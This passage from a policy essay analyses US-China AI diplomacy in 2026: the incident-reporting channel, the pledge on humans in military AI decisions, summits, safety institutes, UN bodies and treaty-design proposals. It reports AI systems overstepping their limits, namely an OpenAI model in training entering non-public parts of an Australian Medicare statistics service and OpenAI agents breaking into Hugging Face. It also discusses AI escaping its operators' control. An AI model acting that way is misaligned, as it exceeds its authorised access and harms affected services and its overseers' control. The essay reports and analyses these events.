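Those gaps could matter within hours if one country's AI entered another's network without orders. In June 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing training and evaluation entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials there would have seen an intrusion from American computers and had no way of knowing that nobody had ordered it. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

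A call from Washington might prevent that, but the company would first have to tell Washington about the incident. Existing reporting rules are slow for this purpose. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at immediate risk.

Governments also have reasons not to report incidents. A government that reports one admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, reveals something about what the model can do and invites blame. Unlike the 1963 hotline, the channel requires one side to admit a failure first. Even then, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

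It is unclear whether the second exchange has taken place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, and accounts of the Shenzhen meeting two days later do not settle the question. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), from late September, shows only that Beijing wanted to continue the exchanges at that point.

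### The pledge on military decisions

Bessent disclosed the agreement on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved.

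These versions would permit different things. If a commander orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the last version allows it because a human launched the operation. The first version probably does not, because choosing a target is a military decision. Armies are much more interested in using AI for that kind of choice than in letting it start wars.

China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi says China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and always keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the foreign ministry's record contains no specific safety mechanism. In late November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of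 military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for the weapons. The United States and China declined to sign. Their presidents may have moved closer to that position over the following nine months. A spoken understanding may also have been easier for the two leaders than a signature, since neither has to define "involved" or tell the armed forces to do anything differently.

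### Which safety work rivals can share

Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing safety methods could also strengthen a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered how serious that problem is in different kinds of research by looking at whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

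They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification means checking that another party is doing what it claims, for example by confirming how much computing power it used to train a model without seeing the model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory should follow when a system behaves unexpectedly. Rivals can agree on either without showing each other how to build anything.

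Tests of dangerous capabilities are riskier to share. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to contain some knowledge of how to make one, and detailed results would show a rival where a model is strong. Governments could still compare how they organise testing, who carries it out and what result would delay a release. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow even that.

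The study is careful, but many of its researchers work on AI safety or governance and have reason to favour cooperation. It does not measure what leaked from any joint project between the two governments. Some safety work is also hard to classify. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

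Neither government has included verification in its announced plans for the dialogue. This is a serious omission if the two countries are in a trust dilemma. The incident channel cannot provide verification, because each government decides for itself what to report.

### Summits and safety institutes

Beyond the two leading powers, the best-known attempts at agreement are the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England.

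| Summit | Signatories of the main statement | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
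| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed | Access to AI and its economic benefits |

The Bletchley Declaration came closest to recognising a common threat. Its signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Six months later in Seoul, ministers took a first step towards limits by promising to work out thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. China did not join them, although Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments there with 15 other firms.

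The number of countries that sign a summit statement is a poor measure of progress on common threats. The United States and China both signed in New Delhi, as they had at Bletchley, and the number of signatories had roughly tripled between the two summits. But the summits' focus had moved from catastrophe to access and growth. The United States and Britain had both refused to sign the earlier Paris statement, and Britain complained partly that it said too little about national security.

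The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, does more practical work but does not include China. Ten members formed it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in several languages. China created its own counterpart, a coalition of research institutions, in early 2025.

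The network has also moved away from the language of safety. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the members gave the network a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. In September 2025 the American centre published an assessment that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and easier to hijack than American ones. The finding may well have been right, but officials had built the institute to examine dangers from AI in general and were now also using it to examine a rival's products.

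### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China readily co-sponsored each other's non-binding AI resolutions at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March and the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries develop AI, in July.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities but do not tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

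In February 2026, 117 countries in the Assembly voted to approve the panel's 40 experts, who included two Americans and two Chinese. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American delegate called the panel an overreach. Because the panel could not regulate anyone, the objection suggests that Washington feared the UN gaining authority over AI more than it disliked the panel's work. Trump took the same view in Shenzhen, where he told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

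Beijing gives up less by supporting the UN because it is behind in developing the strongest AI models, most UN members are developing countries whose support it seeks, and it can veto any binding measure in the Security Council. The Council discussed AI again in September 2026, but only at a briefing, which does not commit its members to anything.

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

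The decision came two days after the Shenzhen meeting, but the talks already had a long history, so the meeting probably did not cause it. The subject is also only partly a common threat, because armies worry about weapons that hit the wrong target but worry more about an enemy whose weapons react faster than theirs.

### Whether fear produced the 2026 agreements

In 2026, AI systems did alarming things, and Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI. The order of these events shows how far the AI systems' behavior could have led to the agreement.

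| Date | AI systems and companies | Relations between Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | Trade truce; leaders plan visits for 2026 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic finishes Mythos and restricts access | |
| May 2026 | Banks repair flaws that Mythos exposed | Beijing summit; leaders agree to an AI dialogue |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Reuters reports plans for official AI talks |
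| September 2026 | AI company leaders call for a slowdown | First session of the dialogue; Washington summit adds the incident channel and extends the truce |
| 15–16 November 2026 | | San Francisco Declaration; new chip limits |
| 19–20 November 2026 | | Shenzhen summit; Bessent announces the military pledge |

The presidents agreed to the dialogue two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it. Anthropic's Mythos model could help to explain it. Lawder reports that officials worried about terrorists or criminals using the model to disrupt the financial system, and the Beijing talks covered that kind of misuse. But the leaders had planned their visits before Anthropic finished Mythos, so the model can have influenced only what they discussed.

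The break-in more plausibly explains the incident channel. In May the reported aim was to keep powerful models away from criminals. Over the summer, an American company's agents attacked an outside platform, and by September the two governments had added a way to report trouble with a country's own models. ChinaTechNews notes that the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. Researchers had proposed such channels years earlier, so the break-in probably hastened the adoption of an existing idea, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the hotline. No published record of the negotiations confirms this.

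The rival explanation is that the AI agreements were by-products of the trade truce. Bessent, who handles trade talks with China, led the American side, and the first session took place during a round of trade talks. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit extended the truce by two months and advanced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and plans for better communication between the two armed forces. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would have been an easy way to make the relationship look productive.

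The 2024 talks fit this explanation too, since they followed an improvement in relations and no AI incident as serious as those of 2026 preceded them. The two governments held no such talks during the 2025 trade war, though AI was advancing quickly. Two rounds of talks are very little evidence, but they suggest that relations have to improve before shared fears can lead to dialogue.

Most plausibly, the thaw made an agreement possible and the year's incidents influenced what was in it. A truce does not explain the choice of subject, because negotiators who wanted only a longer list of results could have agreed on something else, such as more panda loans. The thaw may also account for some of the warm language about shared risk, because each side wanted something else from the other and so had reason to use it.

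Officials and commentators on both sides have instead explained the talks by who is ahead in AI, without mentioning a danger that the two countries share. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be talks if China led. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each account flatters the home side, so neither is reliable evidence of the other's motives.

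Events in the week of the Shenzhen meeting are also evidence against fear of the technology being the dominant motive. Ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Sunday, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on the Monday. The new limits on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump met Xi. If Beijing had entered the AI talks partly to win relief from export controls, it got tighter controls instead. In the interview where he announced the military pledge, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

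Before the May summit, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington continued to compete with China throughout the year and added a few measures against accidents.

The two explanations predict different things for the coming months. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably discuss the future of the tariff truce. If the AI talks are part of the truce, they should lapse when it does. If both governments are worried about the incidents themselves, they should agree on what counts as an incident and keep responding on the channel even during a new tariff dispute.

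## Which institutions each perception predicts

A government that fears an AI accident needs different partners and rules from one that fears a rival's armed forces. Research on treaty design helps identify them by explaining why states open some agreements to everyone and keep others small, and why they inspect compliance with some promises but take others on trust.

### How states design agreements

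Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states deliberately shape institutions to overcome the problems that make cooperation hard. Members may be tempted to cheat or quarrel over who gains most. They may also be unsure what others are doing, what others want, or how the agreement will turn out. The article offers 16 conjectures linking these problems to features of institutions.

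When states are tempted to cheat, the three scholars expect institutions to restrict membership, because a small group can reserve the benefits for those who contribute. They expect the same when states doubt each other's intentions, because a demanding entry condition, such as the political and military reforms that NATO requires, keeps out states that do not share the group's aims. Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organization are both easy to join, so membership reveals little about a state's intentions. Quarrels over who gains most should lead to wider membership, for the reason Snidal gave in his reply to Grieco.

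These predictions can conflict. States in an agreement to limit AI would be tempted to cheat and would also quarrel over relative gains, so the theory predicts both a small group and a large one. Koremenos and her co-authors suggest that states resolve such conflicts by bringing in other issues, which lets them trade concessions or punish cheating on one issue by retaliating on another.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) tested a revised version of the theory on a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. One set of coders judged the problem the states faced, and another recorded the treaty's contents. Separating these tasks guards against the hindsight that weakened Walt's study of alliances.

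Just over half the agreements provide for monitoring, according to the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*. An intergovernmental organisation helps monitor 63% of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. States therefore accept outside checks on weapons, where they have most to lose if a partner cheats. Koremenos also corrects the 2001 article's prediction that states would centralise whenever they could not see what others were doing. In the later work, the choice between outside monitors and self-reporting also depends on whether members would gain by cheating.

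Nearly all the agreements (96%) are flexible in some way. The average one lets members withdraw but has no escape clause, which would let a member suspend its obligations in hard times. Most also run for a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier article, found that states use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk. The superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but other states resisted. The parties settled on 25 years, then extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Fixed terms can also interrupt cooperation. When an American-Russian arms treaty expired in 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for more than a year.

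Since nobody knows how AI will develop, governments should want any agreement to limit it to be short-term and easy to leave. But an easy exit is dangerous if a few months' head start could decide a race. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than the time a departing state takes to gain a decisive lead, and no one knows how long that is.

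Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes omit punishment provisions from agreements by design, noting that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has none while the coffee agreements of the same decade spelled them out in detail. An AI agreement without written penalties could still work if its strongest members punished violators informally, as the superpowers did over nuclear weapons.

The sample includes only agreements that states concluded, so it provides little evidence about why attempts at agreement fail. It also leaves out non-binding declarations, which account for most AI diplomacy so far.

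### From each fear to an institution

If the danger comes from the technology itself, any careless developer could cause a disaster, so an institution that excludes a major developer leaves everyone exposed. Each state benefits more from sharing its research on controlling AI and its testing methods when other states use them, so a body set up to share them could admit every state and would need little policing. The same body should also share warnings, although governments would be reluctant to report their own accidents.

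Limits on development are different because a state could gain a great deal by secretly exceeding them. Treaty-design research would predict a small, closely inspected group for such limits. The group would have to include both leading rivals, since neither could make itself safe without the other. Strong fear of the technology should therefore produce both an open institution for knowledge and a small one for limits.

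If the danger comes from criminals or terrorists, the states that control chips and strong models can protect themselves by denying access. Both leading powers would suffer from an attack, so each has reason to want the other's chips and models kept secure. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian uranium for a similar reason. One seller willing to supply anyone could defeat the effort, so this fear predicts joint control by all the main suppliers, with smaller states following rules that others wrote.

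If states see a rival's AI capability as the danger, they should exclude the rival from their coalition and reserve their best technology for one another. Each great power should also build up its own strength, because its allies may desert it.

A government that fears both the technology and its rival wants the rival's AI to be safer without becoming stronger. Few measures achieve this, but incident alerts, hotlines and promises about nuclear command do, so we should expect them to link the two blocs while competition continues. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* shows how such a government might act. It combines a longer American lead over China with faster work on verification and more diplomacy, on the grounds that the lead would provide time and bargaining power. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, a leader too far ahead no longer sees any reason to share.

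Finally, a government may fear that one country will dominate AI. Waltz would expect such a government to join the weaker side, but China currently leads that side. A separate coalition of middle powers (influential states that cannot compete for first place) makes sense only for governments that distrust both leading countries.

| Perceived source of danger | Institution to expect | Who belongs | Main temptation |
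|---|---|---|---|
| The technology itself | An open body for shared research, testing and warnings; if the fear is strong, inspected limits as well | Everyone for the open body; all leading developers for limits | Hiding accidents, or secretly exceeding the limits |
| Third parties | Joint control of access to chips and models | The leading powers and other suppliers | Selling or publishing what others withhold |
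| A rival's capability | Blocs, export denial and national programmes | Friends of one power, without its rival | Selling to the rival |
| The technology and a rival together | Narrow risk-reduction measures between blocs | Both rivals | Concealing failures |
| One dominant leader | A coalition of middle powers | States that distrust both leaders | Accepting a separate offer from a leader |

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

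In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) combine several of these fears. They reason that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or keeps it, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project. They could bribe insiders to corrupt a model, hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They conclude that if every government understands this, none will dare make an open bid for dominance, and no treaty is needed.

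The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep AI from terrorists, they also propose that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and agree not to release models as capable as expert virologists. To stay competitive, each country would make its own chips and adopt AI in its economy and armed forces.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage works only while governments can detect and attack one another's AI projects. They note that training a leading model may not always take the many thousands of advanced chips it takes now. Security would also have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let a rival's spies in. If attacks are covert, a government may also blame its rival for an ordinary breakdown.

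Hendrycks and colleagues propose a set of understandings between rival governments, which would build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear which actions would provoke which response. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might inspect the sites and report only whether they complied, so that no human learned their secrets.

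This reply makes the proposal safer but harder to distinguish from a treaty. The same paper dismisses a moratorium partly because nobody can verify one. Inspections that could tell an ordinary data centre from a dangerous project would remove much of that objection. The three also wrote in 2025 that mutual sabotage already described the superpowers' position. AI has advanced very quickly since, so the threat has not visibly restrained development, though they could answer that no state has yet made an outright bid for monopoly.

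### A cartel of leaders, or three circles

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The threat they start from is a rival's capability. Each side suspects the other of hiding weapons work behind commercial products, but close inspection would expose too many secrets to be acceptable. Under their proposal, the leading states and companies would leave AI itself unlimited but make military AI recognisable, for instance through coded identifiers, special chips or separate networks.

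They think one country could not run such a system, since American chip controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models. Two countries would not be enough either, because other governments and private companies matter too much. Companies might join to avoid being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost it $600 million a year.

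Vaynman and Volpe write that no government would risk joining their proposed cartel if a state could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating in secret, or if the first to reach AGI could disarm the others. The cartel is therefore least likely to form when governments most fear a rival's AI.

In another chapter of the collection, the political scientist James Fearon offers a partial answer. He argues that even AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a secret lead gives less advantage and the cartel is more feasible. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could be as destabilising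 as a justified one. Even a successful cartel would do little about loss of control, because an AI system can escape its operators' control whether or not it is labelled military.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, try to deal with several fears at once by putting different states in different circles:

- A small circle, starting with the American and British safety institutes, would study the worst things that enemies might do with AI, along with the danger of losing control, and develop defences.
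- A larger circle would bring together the suppliers of computing power and the wider community of safety institutes. Its members might share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted safeguards.
- The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone, as the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs already does.

China would be welcome in the outer two circles if it set up a safety institute. Zelikow and colleagues expect the small circle to make this easier, since allies could keep their most sensitive work there and still discuss common problems with China.

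China has an obvious reason to refuse, because the design is meant to secure "democratic advantage" in AI. The proposal's answer is the precedent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments that share defence secrets with their allies also coordinate exports with non-allies, including Russia. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because American and Russian suppliers were restricting what third countries could buy. The main chip suppliers are now restricting China itself, so China would be asked to help enforce a system aimed mainly at it.

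### Verified limits on superintelligence

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from the threat of losing control of AI. They want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, inspectors and control over chips needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would then halt frontier work until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher compare this future with three others.

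| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, and the top row describes a world in which states have already agreed to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would agree to this, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking and acting independently, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

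Barnett and Scher can reply that a government could want the means of imposing a halt without favouring one, since the same monitoring would help against terrorists and a destabilising race. This could widen support, but even building the off switch would require rivals to admit inspectors and account for their chips. A halt lasting decades also fits poorly with states' preference for fixed terms. A series of shorter, renewable agreements might suit them better, and the 2001 article cites work showing that these can, under some conditions, sustain cooperation as well as one long treaty.

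AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposes limiting what AI is used for instead of stopping its development. He argues that advanced AI could make defence so strong that neither power could conquer the other, with verification to prove that each side's weapons were defensive. He says governments don't pursue this because they think it is impossible, so the side that first sees the possibility should press the other to accept it.

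In Drexler's illustration, each side gets 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, either could win or lose 100. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose defence, but this does not quite follow from his payoffs, because a state sure of its rival's restraint would still get 100 by breaking the deal and only 95 by keeping it. If an even race is worth 0 on average, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The gain from breaking the deal is small, though, and if detection sent both sides back to an even race, a chance of detection just over 5% would be enough to make keeping the deal the better choice.

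The claim that defence can win is more doubtful than the claim that states would accept the bargain. Drexler treats it as nearly a truism that enough well-placed AI can stop any attack, while Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

### A coalition without the two leaders

Mark Carney's call for countries between the great powers to combine assumes that depending on either power is dangerous. These countries have some leverage. Zelikow and colleagues list the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as the places that dominate the chip supply chain outside China, and only the United States among them is a superpower. If the other five acted together, they could demand access to the strongest models, a role in testing them, or restraint from both great powers. They could also build models jointly, as European countries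 do physics research at CERN. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint project than in a national one.

But all five rely on the United States for weapons or protection, so they would be threatening their own protector. Washington could also break up the coalition by offering one member better terms. So far, the Dutch and Japanese governments have used their position in the supply chain to restrict China, alongside the United States.

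A coalition of US allies could start with modest demands. Its members want reliable access to American models, and the United States wants their factories, so they could bargain without breaking the alliance. A demand that both superpowers stop developing stronger AI would be much harder to enforce, because the coalition would have to withhold equipment from the United States, its protector, and withstand retaliation.

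### The institutions that exist in December 2026

| Institution to expect | Nearest equivalent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Open body for research, testing and warnings | UN scientific panel, network of safety institutes, World AI Cooperation Organization | Partial, with the functions scattered |
| Joint control of access by leading powers | None; Washington and Beijing discussed best practices against criminal misuse | Gap |
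| Blocs, export denial and national programmes | Pax Silica, American chip controls, Chinese and American chip subsidies | Close |
| Narrow measures between blocs | US-China dialogue, incident channel, pledge on military decisions | Close in form, vague in content |
| Coalition of middle powers | None; governments mostly spend at home | Gap |
| Binding, inspected limits on capability | None | Gap |

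The institutions predicted by fear of a rival are the most developed, and governments spend the most on them. Pax Silica fits this prediction less well than the chip controls do, because many of its members seem to have joined for investment.

Fear of the technology would lead one to expect a body that is open to all and tests models for risks, but no single body fits that description. The UN panel assesses risks but does not test models. The safety institutes test models together but leave out China, so their membership is roughly that of a bloc. The Chinese-led organization is open to all but works mainly on standards and access to AI.

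Koremenos's findings suggest that outside monitoring matters more when states have both an incentive to cheat and a way to conceal it. Both conditions apply to the incident channel, yet it relies entirely on self-reporting. The channel's link to the trade talks fits the theory better, because states often link issues when one alone would not sustain a deal. Koremenos and her co-authors warn that linked deals can also fail together.

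The absence of joint control over access is more surprising. Both governments say they fear terrorists and criminals with AI, and the nuclear precedent suggests that rivals find it easier to restrict others than themselves. One likely reason is that Chinese companies gain users and influence by publishing strong models for anyone to download, so a joint system would take away one of China's main advantages. Another is that Washington already restricts China's access to chips, and a shared licensing system would require it to treat the main target of those restrictions as a partner.

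The declaration on military AI signed in Spain may be the closest thing to a middle-power coalition. The United States and China declined to join it, although it was open to both.

The lack of a limit on capability is consistent with governments fearing their rivals more than the technology, but slow diplomacy could also explain it. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the first American-Soviet nuclear agreement took 18 years to reach, and Washington and Beijing held their first official talks on AI only in 2024. But American and Soviet negotiators were already bargaining over inspections before the nuclear agreement, while inspections are not yet on the American-Chinese agenda.
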